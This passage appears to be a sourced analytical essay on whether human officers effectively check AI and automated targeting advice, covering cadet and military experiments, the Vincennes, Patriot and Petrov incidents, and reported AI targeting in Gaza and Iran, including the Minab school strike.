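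A repeat of the experiment with future officers was more encouraging. For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. They estimated that in the easier rounds, where participants could verify the answer, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 8.3% of cases and the civilians in 18.2%.

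These rates include rounds in which the participant had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had nothing to change. In the practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the civilians 52%. If their first answers in the experiment were about as accurate, wrong advice led the cadets to abandon roughly 11% of their correct answers and the civilians 35%. This calculation is rough because the practice rounds had no time limit, but it suggests that the published percentages understate how often wrong advice persuaded people who had been right.

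Kahn and colleagues think military education probably helped, but accept that they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI than the earlier participants, came from one American institution rather than nine countries, and took part three years later. They were also much better at the task. The difference between the groups remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores and AI background, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill.

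Cadets also changed their answers more often when told that their adviser had been extensively tested, in 8.5% of rounds compared with 4.6% when told it was still in training. Whether the adviser was human or AI made little difference. Giving more weight to a better-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but in this experiment the "tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. A military that exaggerated the testing of its software could exploit this tendency to make officers trust the software too much.

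### Distrust of good advice

People who resist wrong advice may resist correct advice too. Psychologists use the term "algorithm aversion" for rejecting a machine's answer in favour of a person's judgement despite evidence that the machine is better. An officer can cause deaths by disbelieving an accurate warning that children are in a building, as well as by believing a false report that it is a headquarters.

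The most realistic recent evidence comes from *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross reconstructed an AI targeting system in military use and tested it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, which appears in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion rather than the automation bias many people feared. According to Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially if the expected civilian harm was high. More detailed information removed the difference.

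This is important evidence against the assumption that soldiers will approve whatever a computer proposes. Shereshevsky is right that legal writers have often repeated that assumption without testing it. But the result shows how willing people were to approve a strike, not how well they could tell a wrong target from a right one. Suppose 70% of officers would approve a strike on the taxi firm if an analyst recommended it, and 60% if software did. This would be algorithm aversion, but most officers would still approve the strike when software recommended it.

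It is also unclear whether the extra information improved anyone's judgement. The information made people as willing to act on the software's proposals as on an analyst's, which is good if the proposals are sound, but a detailed explanation could also make a mistaken proposal more convincing. Shereshevsky describes the work as a single study with clear limitations, and its participants knew that no strike would follow.

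The cadet experiment reports even greater aversion, but its figure is probably misleading. Kahn and colleagues found that both cadets and civilians rejected correct AI advice about 45% of the time, far more often than they followed wrong advice. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions, there should be about 524 rounds with AI advice, and the calculation uses 516. It therefore appears to include all such rounds, and to count as "aversion" those in which the cadet was already right and the AI agreed. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the machine from confidence in one's own first answer.

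### Does a person improve on the machine?

If people follow some bad advice and reject some good advice, adding a person to a machine could make the result better or worse. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the human-AI combinations, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, much as the officer does.

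Hedges' *g* expresses a difference in standard deviations so that researchers can compare different tasks. By this measure, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23. When the person was better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54.

An experiment that Vaccaro and colleagues use as an example shows both effects with the same screen layout, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI:

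| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

With the reviews, people were little better than chance, and with their involvement there were four fewer correct answers in every hundred than when the AI worked alone. With the birds, people knew enough to recognise many of the AI's mistakes and to accept its help where they needed it. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the machine. This hypothesis fits the results for the cadets, who were much better than the civilians at recognising aircraft and followed bad advice less often.

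Those experiments mostly predate today's AI systems. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) reviewed 420 papers on generative AI, which includes language models, and found the same pattern. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The second figure rests on only 171 results, compared with 1,955 for the first, because most researchers never measured how the AI did alone. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for this update, and humans checked just 30 papers at each stage. Even so, the similarity to the earlier results is striking, because the studies are largely separate and the machines are more capable.

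Asaro argues that a machine good at telling civilians from fighters could advise a person instead of replacing one. Experiments answer part of this argument. People usually do better with a machine's advice than without it, but where the machine is already better at the task, adding a person usually makes the combination less accurate than the machine alone. Results vary widely between experiments, so the averages cannot predict how a particular targeting system would perform. A designer would have to test the officer alone, the software alone and the two together, and few studies of military decisions have done all three.

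### From volunteers to trained crews

Experiments with students and online volunteers are a good way to find out whether something has an effect. Because Holbrook and colleagues controlled when the robot disagreed, we can be confident that disagreement itself changed people's minds. We can be much less confident that the same percentage of trained crews would give way. A trained crew knows its equipment, may recognise a familiar fault and expects to answer for the outcome. It may also be exhausted, have a superior waiting for a decision, and be used to software that is nearly always right. Because some of these differences should make a crew more alert than a volunteer and others less alert, we can't simply adjust the laboratory figure up or down.

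In the 2026 meta-analysis, people recruited through online work platforms gained less from AI than other participants did, although the 2024 analysis found no significant difference. Experiments that rely on these platforms could therefore underestimate how well professionals would use the same tool.

Surveys of senior officers provide only part of the missing evidence. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) asked officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges what shaped their trust in AI for strategic decisions. But an officer who expresses cautious views about AI in a survey may still miss an error at the end of a long shift.

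Time pressure is better studied in medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on assessing tissue samples, people gave the AI's advice more weight when they were short of time. Wrong advice then reduced their performance more than time pressure alone would explain. But the AI also offset some of the overall drop in performance caused by hurrying, and automation bias was not the main bias the experiment found. This suggests that when the officer has only one minute, software can be most useful if it is right and most dangerous if it is wrong.

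Most experiments also last less than an hour, while an officer may work with the same system for months. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets spent three months on command exercises with an adviser, 41 of them with a robot and 21 with a person. The cadets then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war, choosing from five options. The option with the fewest total deaths sacrificed all the civilians.

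Thirty of the 62 changed their answer after advice to minimise total deaths. The robot and the human adviser had about equal influence, at 49% and 48%. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. Just over half of the 30 ended with their original answer.

There was no correct answer, so this was not automation bias in the usual sense, and changing one's mind after hearing an argument can be reasonable. The study also had no group that answered three times without advice, so some cadets might have changed their answers anyway. The result is still worrying for refusals based on moral judgement rather than facts. An officer who thinks a strike is disproportionate may abandon that view when an adviser stresses the military benefit, but might have kept it if the same adviser had first mentioned the people living nearby.

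### Why rare errors are the hardest to catch

In the drone and aircraft experiments, the advice was wrong about half the time. No military would knowingly field software that bad, so an officer would see fewer errors. If one nomination in a thousand is wrong and the officer reviews 50 a day, a mistake will appear about once every 20 days. After hundreds of good nominations, the officer has little reason to expect the next one to be bad. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera that found people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

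Missed errors can also make people trust a machine more than they should. If the officer approves a strike on the taxi firm and nobody investigates the rubble, the records will show another destroyed command post, and the officer will trust the software more.

When the machine's errors are rare, a refusal is also less likely to be correct. The influenced officer in the earlier example, who saw the machine's label before the evidence, refused 40% of wrong nominations and 5% of right ones. The table applies those invented rates to 1,000 nominations from software of different quality. It counts both strikes on wrong targets and refusals of real ones as mistakes.

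| Nominations that are wrong | Wrong ones the officer stops | Real targets the officer refuses | Mistakes without the officer | Mistakes with the officer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 80 | 40 | 200 | 160 |
| 50 | 20 | 48 | 50 | 78 |
| 10 | 4 | 50 | 10 | 56 |

The officer prevents more mistakes than they cause when the software is poor, but with the best software they make the total number of mistakes more than five times as high. Vaccaro and colleagues found this pattern when the AI was better than the person, and it can occur even if the officer's skill stays the same.

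However, counting all mistakes equally is a poor way to judge an approval step. The 0.85 threshold for launching a strike implied that hitting the wrong building was about 5.7 times as bad as sparing a real command post. On that basis, the officer is clearly worth keeping in the middle row, where 20 prevented wrongful strikes outweigh 48 missed targets. In the bottom row, the officer is worth keeping only if a wrongful strike is more than about 12 times as bad. Many people would think it is, particularly if the building is full of families and the army can look again at a refused target tomorrow, but someone whose town is under fire from that command post might disagree.

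It would be hard to establish how often an officer catches a machine's errors. If one nomination in a hundred were wrong, a test would need 10,000 nominations to include 100 wrong ones, and even then it would measure the officer's success rate only to within about ten percentage points. Researchers therefore make errors common in their experiments, but this gives participants more reason to be suspicious than they would have at work.

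A commander has the same difficulty in judging the officer's record. In the bottom row, 50 of the officer's 54 refusals spared real targets. The commander may reasonably ask the officer to refuse less often, but an officer who complies by approving more nominations of every kind will also approve some of the four wrong ones they would have stopped.

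## What do past air-defence and missile-warning incidents show?

Air-defence crews had to catch rare machine errors long before any officer reviewed a target list drawn up by AI. In 1983 a Soviet officer rejected a false warning of nuclear attack. In 1988 an American cruiser shot down an airliner, and in 2003 American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. People were on duty in all these cases, so their presence can't explain why only the Soviet one ended well.

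### Iran Air 655

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas, a shared civilian and military airfield. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the Airbus, killing all 290 people on board.

The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared what the crew of the USS Vincennes said with the data recorded by the ship's Aegis system.

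| | Ship's recorded data at launch | Ship's report after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | 12,950 feet, climbing | 7,800 feet, descending |
| Speed | 385 knots | 445 knots |
| Identification signal | Civilian code only | Military code linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |

An operator selected the airliner on his console as it took off, but the device that read identification signals stayed set to the area around the airfield unless he moved it by hand. He did not move it for almost 90 seconds. It probably picked up a signal from a military aircraft on the ground, and he wrongly announced that the airliner was an F-14.

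The reported descent is harder to explain. A petty officer called out falling altitudes while his own screen showed the aircraft climbing. Investigators suggested that stress had led to "scenario fulfilment", the tendency Arkin described, or that he had confused altitude with distance, which was decreasing. Three others on watch supported him, but Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted that they may not have reached this view independently. If they were repeating what they had heard over the ship's internal circuit, the four reports amounted to one piece of evidence. Another crew member remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, which matched the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missiles hit, when it was falling into the sea.

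The captain, Will Rogers, learned of the aircraft about four minutes before firing, but General George Crist, head of US Central Command, estimated that he had less than a minute to make the decision. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held back because the aircraft gave off no military radar signals. When an officer called out that it might be a commercial flight, Rogers raised a hand in acknowledgement. The large shared screens couldn't display altitude, so Rogers relied on his senior air-defence adviser, who passed on reports that the aircraft was descending without checking the console in front of him.

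Rogers had the authority to hold fire, which would have saved the airliner, but the information went wrong somewhere between the sensors and him. The investigation concluded that he might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in the ship's system. This is nearly the reverse of automation bias, because the crew's mistakes displaced correct machine data.

Senior officers disagreed about whether the altitude report was pivotal. Crist thought it may have been, but Crowe doubted it, because an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and Rogers had other reasons for suspicion, including the aircraft's failure to answer repeated warnings. That silence was weak evidence, however, because the airliner's pilot was probably too busy to monitor the emergency frequency and the warnings didn't make clear which aircraft the ship was addressing.

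A second American warship, the USS Sides, was about 18 miles away and tracked the same aircraft. The ship's captain judged the aircraft harmless, partly because it emitted no radar signals and F-14s had little ability to attack ships. This shows that a correct judgement was possible in the time available. But the judgement was easier to make on the Sides, because the aircraft was not heading for the ship and the ship was not in the gun battle.

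The Navy officers who ran the inquiry were judging their own service and had no access to the airliner's flight recorder. They recommended no disciplinary action, and Crowe held Iran principally responsible. Those opinions deserve more caution than the recorded data, which contradicted the Navy crew's account.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot crew shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The crew's screen had shown the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. They had about a minute to respond. They sent an electronic challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and fired after receiving no reply.

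*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British board of inquiry, describes a long chain of causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault that its crew didn't know about. Patriot's software recognised anti-radiation missiles by broad criteria, which a descending Tornado met. Those criteria were based on missiles from around the world rather than on the threat in Iraq. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft used. Its own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only through a neighbouring battery.

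The crew may also have counted the missing reply twice. The software had already treated it as one sign of a hostile missile, so it could not independently confirm the label. Waiting would have helped more, because the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews, in the board's words, to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

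After this, commanders left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that they could check targets before firing. Nothing could fire until someone made the launchers ready. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how this safeguard failed. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had led the Army's study of Patriot crews after the war.

Radar interference produced a false ballistic missile track. An officer at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 instead. Its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, was killed on 2 April while returning to his aircraft carrier, The Register (2004) reported.

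This case is in some ways more troubling than the Tornado case because, on Hawley's account, the person who took the action needed for the launch had not decided to fire. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to stop the interceptor in flight. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight and that the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. The officer's position resembles Elish's moral crumple zone.

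The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, considered the errors in light of how many aircraft were flying. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles, a ratio of more than 4,000 to one. If software mislabelled one friendly flight in 1,000, it would raise about four false alarms for every real missile. The board thought the largely automatic procedure suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor fit when most aircraft overhead were friendly.

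The board also found that the "information architecture" needed to share a picture of the sky was missing, and said a Patriot crew could be "very much alone". The term covers what information reaches the people who decide, where it comes from, its order and form, and how they can check it.

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, and two of them hit friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, traced this to decisions made years earlier. Operational tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but training never covered this and consisted largely of "rote drills". The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions. Hawley, who led the investigation, had warned of such problems in a 1992 paper. This gives the diagnosis some credibility, but it also means that he was partly testing his own theory.

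Automation also had benefits. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had certainly or probably succeeded against all nine ballistic missiles, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Hawley accepts that people can't direct each step of such an engagement quickly enough, and that a crew can trust the automation too little as well as too much.

### Stanislav Petrov's false alarm

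Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that five American missiles were on their way. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a period of high tension, with the United States preparing to deploy new missiles in Europe. Stanislav Petrov, the lieutenant colonel in charge at the bunker near Moscow that received the satellite warnings, had a few minutes to assess the report. He told his superiors that it was a false alarm.

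He had several reasons for doubt. His training had led him to expect a much larger attack, and a Sun Journal account describes him wondering why there were only five missiles. He also knew the system unusually well. *Nuclear Near Miss* (Russia Matters, 2018) reports that he spent most of his time refining its software, and that the Soviet Union had put the system into service in late 1982, before it was fully ready.

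Ground-based radar showed nothing unusual, but this was little evidence of a false alarm. According to Physics Today, radar would have detected real missiles only some minutes later. Until then, it was about as likely to show nothing in an attack as in a false alarm.

The broadcaster RFE/RL quotes Petrov as saying, "I had a funny feeling in my gut". He may have used his expertise to recognise quickly that something was wrong and supplied the reasons later, or he may have guessed. A satellite had mistaken sunlight reflected from clouds for a launch, and the program that should have filtered it out had failed. Petrov's superiors first praised him and later reprimanded him over paperwork.

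The evidence about Petrov is much thinner than the evidence about the Vincennes. Public accounts of what he saw and thought depend heavily on interviews he gave years later, and there is no published recording to check them against second by second. If the Vincennes crew could misremember an altitude within days, Petrov could also have misremembered his reasons by the time he gave those interviews. Books that only repeat the interviews would not corroborate his account.

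The evidence does not fully support the popular claim that Petrov saved the world. Soviet forces were designed mainly to survive an attack and then retaliate, so Soviet leaders might have waited even if he had confirmed the warning. His judgement was still valuable because it kept a false report from going up the chain of command as a real one.

### Why did the outcomes differ?

| Condition | Vincennes | Tornado | F/A-18 | Petrov |
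|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Failed: correct data didn't reach the captain | Failed: no reply and poor links to other units | Failed: false track | Partly held: he knew the system's weaknesses, but radar couldn't yet help |
| Time | Failed: under a minute to decide | Failed: about a minute | Failed: the launch followed the order automatically | Partly held: a few minutes |
| Competence | Mixed: experienced adviser, poor checking | Failed: little training in spotting false alarms | Failed: the order had an effect the officer didn't intend | Held |
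| Freedom to refuse | Held, under fear of attack | Weak: training favoured firing early | Weak, for the same reason | Apparently held |
| Effect on the outcome | Held | Held | Failed: a step meant as preparation caused the launch | Uncertain: others would decide on retaliation |

The time available explains part of the difference. A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and the Patriot crew that shot down the F/A-18 had no separate moment to decide whether to fire. But the captain of the Sides judged the airliner correctly in the same few minutes that the Vincennes crew misjudged it, and the Vincennes crew needed only seconds to read its altitude from a console.

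The amount of training explains less about these incidents. The Navy had rated the Vincennes at its highest level of readiness before it sailed, and the adviser who passed on the false altitude had served aboard for five years. Petrov knew how his own system could fail, while the Patriot crews lacked that knowledge of theirs. Hawley wrote that an automated system with "an inadequately trained crew is a de facto fully automated system". That fits the Patriot cases well, but not the Vincennes, where the automated data were right.

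Operators' expectations contributed to mistakes in two of these incidents and helped prevent one in a third. The Vincennes crew had been warned of a possible attack over the Fourth of July weekend and knew that Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas. In the previous month, 125 of the 150 challenges that American ships in the Gulf issued went to Iranian military aircraft and only two to commercial ones. The Patriot crew were watching for missiles and mistook an aircraft for one. Petrov expected any real attack to be massive, so he doubted a warning of a small one, but the same expectation would have made the alarm more convincing if the fault had produced 500 false launches.

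Independent evidence seems to matter most when someone knows how to use it. The Tornado crew had almost no such evidence. The Vincennes crew had plenty, including altitude readings and the judgement of the crew on the Sides, but it didn't reach or persuade Rogers. Two sailors on the Sides identified the aircraft as a pilgrimage flight and remembered telling a senior officer, who didn't remember this. Petrov had little outside confirmation, but he could compare the alarm with what he knew about American strategy and Soviet software.

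Luck played a part in every case. The Tornado's equipment failed without warning its crew, and the F/A-18 happened to be where the interceptor was searching. The fault in Petrov's warning system produced a report of a suspiciously small attack, on a night when the officer in charge knew the software. A less knowledgeable officer might have accepted the warning, or might have rejected it for worse reasons and received the same credit.

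### The limits of three famous cases

These incidents are a poor sample because they are famous for how they ended. They can't show how often people catch false alarms, because uneventful decisions rarely lead to a public inquiry. They also leave out some serious failures, such as the false alarms that American warning systems produced in June 1980, which are the subject of *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023).

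They also leave out cases in which people died because someone hesitated. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the USS Stark, and the US Navy then told its captains that they didn't have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Rogers knew about the Stark, and the US Department of Defense listed it among the influences on his decision. A study of only wrongful launches would always make holding fire look wise. If the missiles in 1983 had been real, historians might now cite Petrov's decision as dangerously complacent.

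Even with a better sample, the cases differed in too many ways to isolate a single cause. Rogers and the Patriot crew believed they would be hit within moments, while Petrov's task was to assess a warning and pass it on. The equipment, training and consequences of a mistake also differed. Hawley concludes from 35 years of work on Patriot that specialists can predict well what kinds of error people will make with an automated system, but can only poorly predict when or how often those errors will happen.

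## What happens when machines propose targets faster than people can check them?

The Patriot crews had about a minute to decide because they believed a missile was coming at them. An apartment block in Gaza or a naval base in Iran will usually still be there in an hour. If the officers who approved strikes on such places had only seconds for each, the main reason was the pace their own side had set, which software helped make possible.

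The evidence about these campaigns is weaker than that about the Vincennes. Most accounts of how staff checked targets come from anonymous sources, and the Israeli military denies much of what they say. The Pentagon has not published its findings on the strike that killed about 120 children at an Iranian school.

### Lavender

Pressure for more targets came from Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. About 48 hours into the war in Gaza, Herzi Halevi, then the army's chief of staff, told the cabinet that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and Halevi answered that the army didn't have that many approved. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, takes this exchange from an account in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth. The army later reported a total of 15,000 targets for the first 35 days, more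 than twice as many as in its entire 51-day war in Gaza in 2014.

The best-known account of where some of these targets came from is *'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. It relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said that the Lavender software had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that in the first weeks of the war the army let officers adopt its lists without checking why it had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence.

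One of the officers described the human role as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers knew that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases. Other software, including "Where's Daddy?", tracked the marked people so that the army could bomb them once they went home, usually at night and with their families there.

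Lavender reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many features they shared with known militants. Fortune (2024) noted in a summary that the data behind the system included some civil defence workers, but warned that it could not verify the officers' claims. If engineers label rescue workers as militants, the software may learn to treat a rescue worker's habits as suspicious.

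If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it by mistake. Checking everyone for 20 seconds would have taken about 206 hours, or five working weeks for one person. Suppose that almost all real militants are men. The software would be more likely to confuse a militant with his brother, or with the man who bought his old phone, than with a woman. If 90% of the people marked by mistake were men, rejecting the women would cut the error rate only from 10% to about 9%. If half were men, it would cut the rate to about 5%.

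Even a perfect identification would have established only who the target was. An officer who spends 20 seconds confirming that a suspect is a man learns nothing about whether children are asleep in the next room, so the check can't support a judgement about proportionality.

### What the Israeli military denies

In a statement to the Guardian, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) disputed some of these allegations directly and answered others by describing its rules.

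| What the officers said | What the IDF replied |
|---|---|
| Lavender marks people as suspected militants | The IDF has no AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one. The "system" is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence |
| Officers could adopt its lists without studying the evidence | Directives require analysts to examine each target independently |
| A review could take 20 seconds | No figure for how long reviews took |
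| The army bombed low-ranking suspects at home as a first option | The IDF rejects the claim of a policy to kill tens of thousands of people in their homes, and assesses expected civilian harm for each target |

The accounts in the first row do conflict, though perhaps less than they seem to, because a database that cross-references intelligence about individuals can produce a ranked list of them if somebody sorts it by score. In the second row, both accounts could be true, because an army can require an independent examination that its officers skip. The IDF also said that the database is not a list of confirmed militants whom it may attack. That would be reassuring if analysts confirmed each name afterwards, but the officers said they often did not.

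Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which compares the two accounts, notes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from a British defence think tank, finds that the evidence suggests the IDF sought speed more than accuracy, but accepts that nobody can fully check the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four of the IDF's digital tools and concluded that they relied on approximations and faulty data.

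### What later investigations add

*'NAZA'* (Abraham and Szor, 2026), a documentary released in September 2026 and named after the Hebrew military acronym for collateral damage, describes three years of interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers. One officer said that in hundreds of cases he had cleared a strike knowing that a family was going about its normal life. In many cases the intended target turned out not to be in the house. The soldiers also described hacking mobile phones to locate people, according to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026).

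The film adds a good deal of detail, but not 24 new confirmations of what the six officers said. It builds on reporting that Abraham and others published from 2023 to 2025, which already included some of its testimony. All the witnesses are anonymous, and they chose to speak to journalists who were openly critical of the war. But they were describing their own conduct, some with pride, which makes it less likely that they invented it to discredit the army.

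Grobman (2026), in *NAZA's allegation of a system*, objects that the film mistakes part of the targeting process for the whole, because intelligence and estimates of civilian harm were inputs to decisions other people made. An analyst may never see the legal review that follows. But the officer who cleared strikes on families did more than supply an input, and an input can determine the decision if the next person has no way to question it.

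The officers' account also fits poorly with the experiments in *Black Box Warfare*, in which Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve strikes that software had proposed. But no commander was demanding more targets from the participants, and an officer who distrusts a list may still work through it under orders.

The scale of the destruction is much better documented than the reviews. Ben Daniel cites UN satellite analysis which found that by July 2025 the war had damaged or destroyed about 193,000 buildings, 78% of all structures in Gaza. Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths by February 2026, and a month earlier Israeli military officials had reportedly accepted a figure of about 70,000. These totals don't show how many people died because Lavender had marked someone. *„Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system“* (2026), an interview with Taylor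 Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, discusses an analysis which found that Lavender violates humanitarian law, but without access to the system, such an analysis has to rely on accounts that the IDF disputes.

### Maven in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel began their war on Iran on 28 February 2026. In the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, O'Connor (2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with the help of Maven Smart System, and that the figure reached 13,000 within a month. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Klare (2026) reports that senior officials said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them.

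Accounts differ more on what the language models inside these systems did. Maven included Claude, a model made by Anthropic. The Decoder cites earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) wrote that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. An officer who sees both as marks on a map may find little difference between a point of interest and a suggested target. *Trump Admin Admits to Using Grok to Bomb Iran In Federal Lawsuit* (Akram-Boshar, 2026) reports that the US government also stated in a federal lawsuit that AI from Elon Musk's company helped to enable strikes on Iran.

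### The review arithmetic

Whether people can properly check a thousand targets in a day depends on how long a proper check takes.

| Review time per target | Person-hours for 1,000 targets | People needed, each working 24 hours without a break |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 | 1 |
| 20 minutes | 333 | 14 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 84 |

Reviewing about 1,000 targets a day for 20 minutes each would take 42 people on eight-hour shifts, a small staff for a war. The Israeli campaign had 15,000 targets in 35 days, or about 430 a day, which 18 people on the same shifts could have reviewed for 20 minutes each. If the officers' account of 20-second reviews is accurate, a shortage of people does little to excuse them.

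A commander who had to approve 1,000 targets personally in 24 hours would have 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping or doing anything else. Hiring more analysts and lawyers would not give the commander more time per target unless the military also let other people approve targets.

Cutting staff also reduces the time people can spend on each target. The XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had once taken 2,000. A team of 20 working 12-hour shifts on 1,000 targets a day would have about 14 minutes of human work per target to cover every task from finding it to assessing the damage. A staff of 2,000 would have 24 hours. Software may do most of those tasks well enough that 14 minutes is plenty, but if it doesn't, the team has little spare time to do them itself.

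The number of strikes per day in Iran doesn't show how long anyone spent reviewing each target, because staff may have vetted many of the targets before the war. According to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which draws partly on Washington Post reporting, American planners had been developing targets there for several years and reportedly added hundreds of locations in the weeks before the attack. If analysts had studied a missile base for a month in 2025, a short final check in February 2026 could have been enough.

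This caveat matters less as a war goes on. In July Admiral Cooper reportedly told the Pentagon and the White House that the list of targets in Iran was mostly exhausted. Any targets that staff add after that won't have had years of study. Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence on a target. He was giving a warning as an outside expert rather than reporting measured review times.

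Vetting a target early has another cost, which is that the facts can change before the attack.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers. The school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base, and reports indicate that the US military thought it was hitting the base.

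The United States was almost certainly responsible. A preliminary military inquiry found this likely. Experts identified fragments of a Tomahawk missile, and Just Security notes that the United States was the only country in the war known to operate Tomahawks. The inquiry attributed the error to outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Pentagon's main producer of foreign military intelligence. The New York Times suggests the coding may have been neglected because Iran's navy had not been among the agency's top priorities.

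Journalists have since reported several more specific failures, nearly all from unnamed officials:

- Years before the strike, an analyst noticed changes at the site, but the note never reached the people who needed it because the military's systems were not connected. The Decoder takes this from the Los Angeles Times.
- Staff ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency", although the software for developing targets displayed the alerts. Three sources told CNN this, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*.
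- Staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI contributed, along with flawed intelligence and old satellite images. Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, relays this from a Bloomberg investigation that cited officials involved in the Pentagon's review.

The headline on Erfan's article overstates its contents, since AI is one of four causes listed and the Pentagon has not officially named a cause. The reports also describe different kinds of failure. Later staff may have lacked information because an analyst's note went astray, or they may have seen an alert and dismissed it because they lacked the time or the will to act on it, or both.

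People disagree most about the software's role. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). But former military leaders told Semafor that the naval complex would have been a deliberate target, one that staff select in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir has said there is no evidence its software was at fault.

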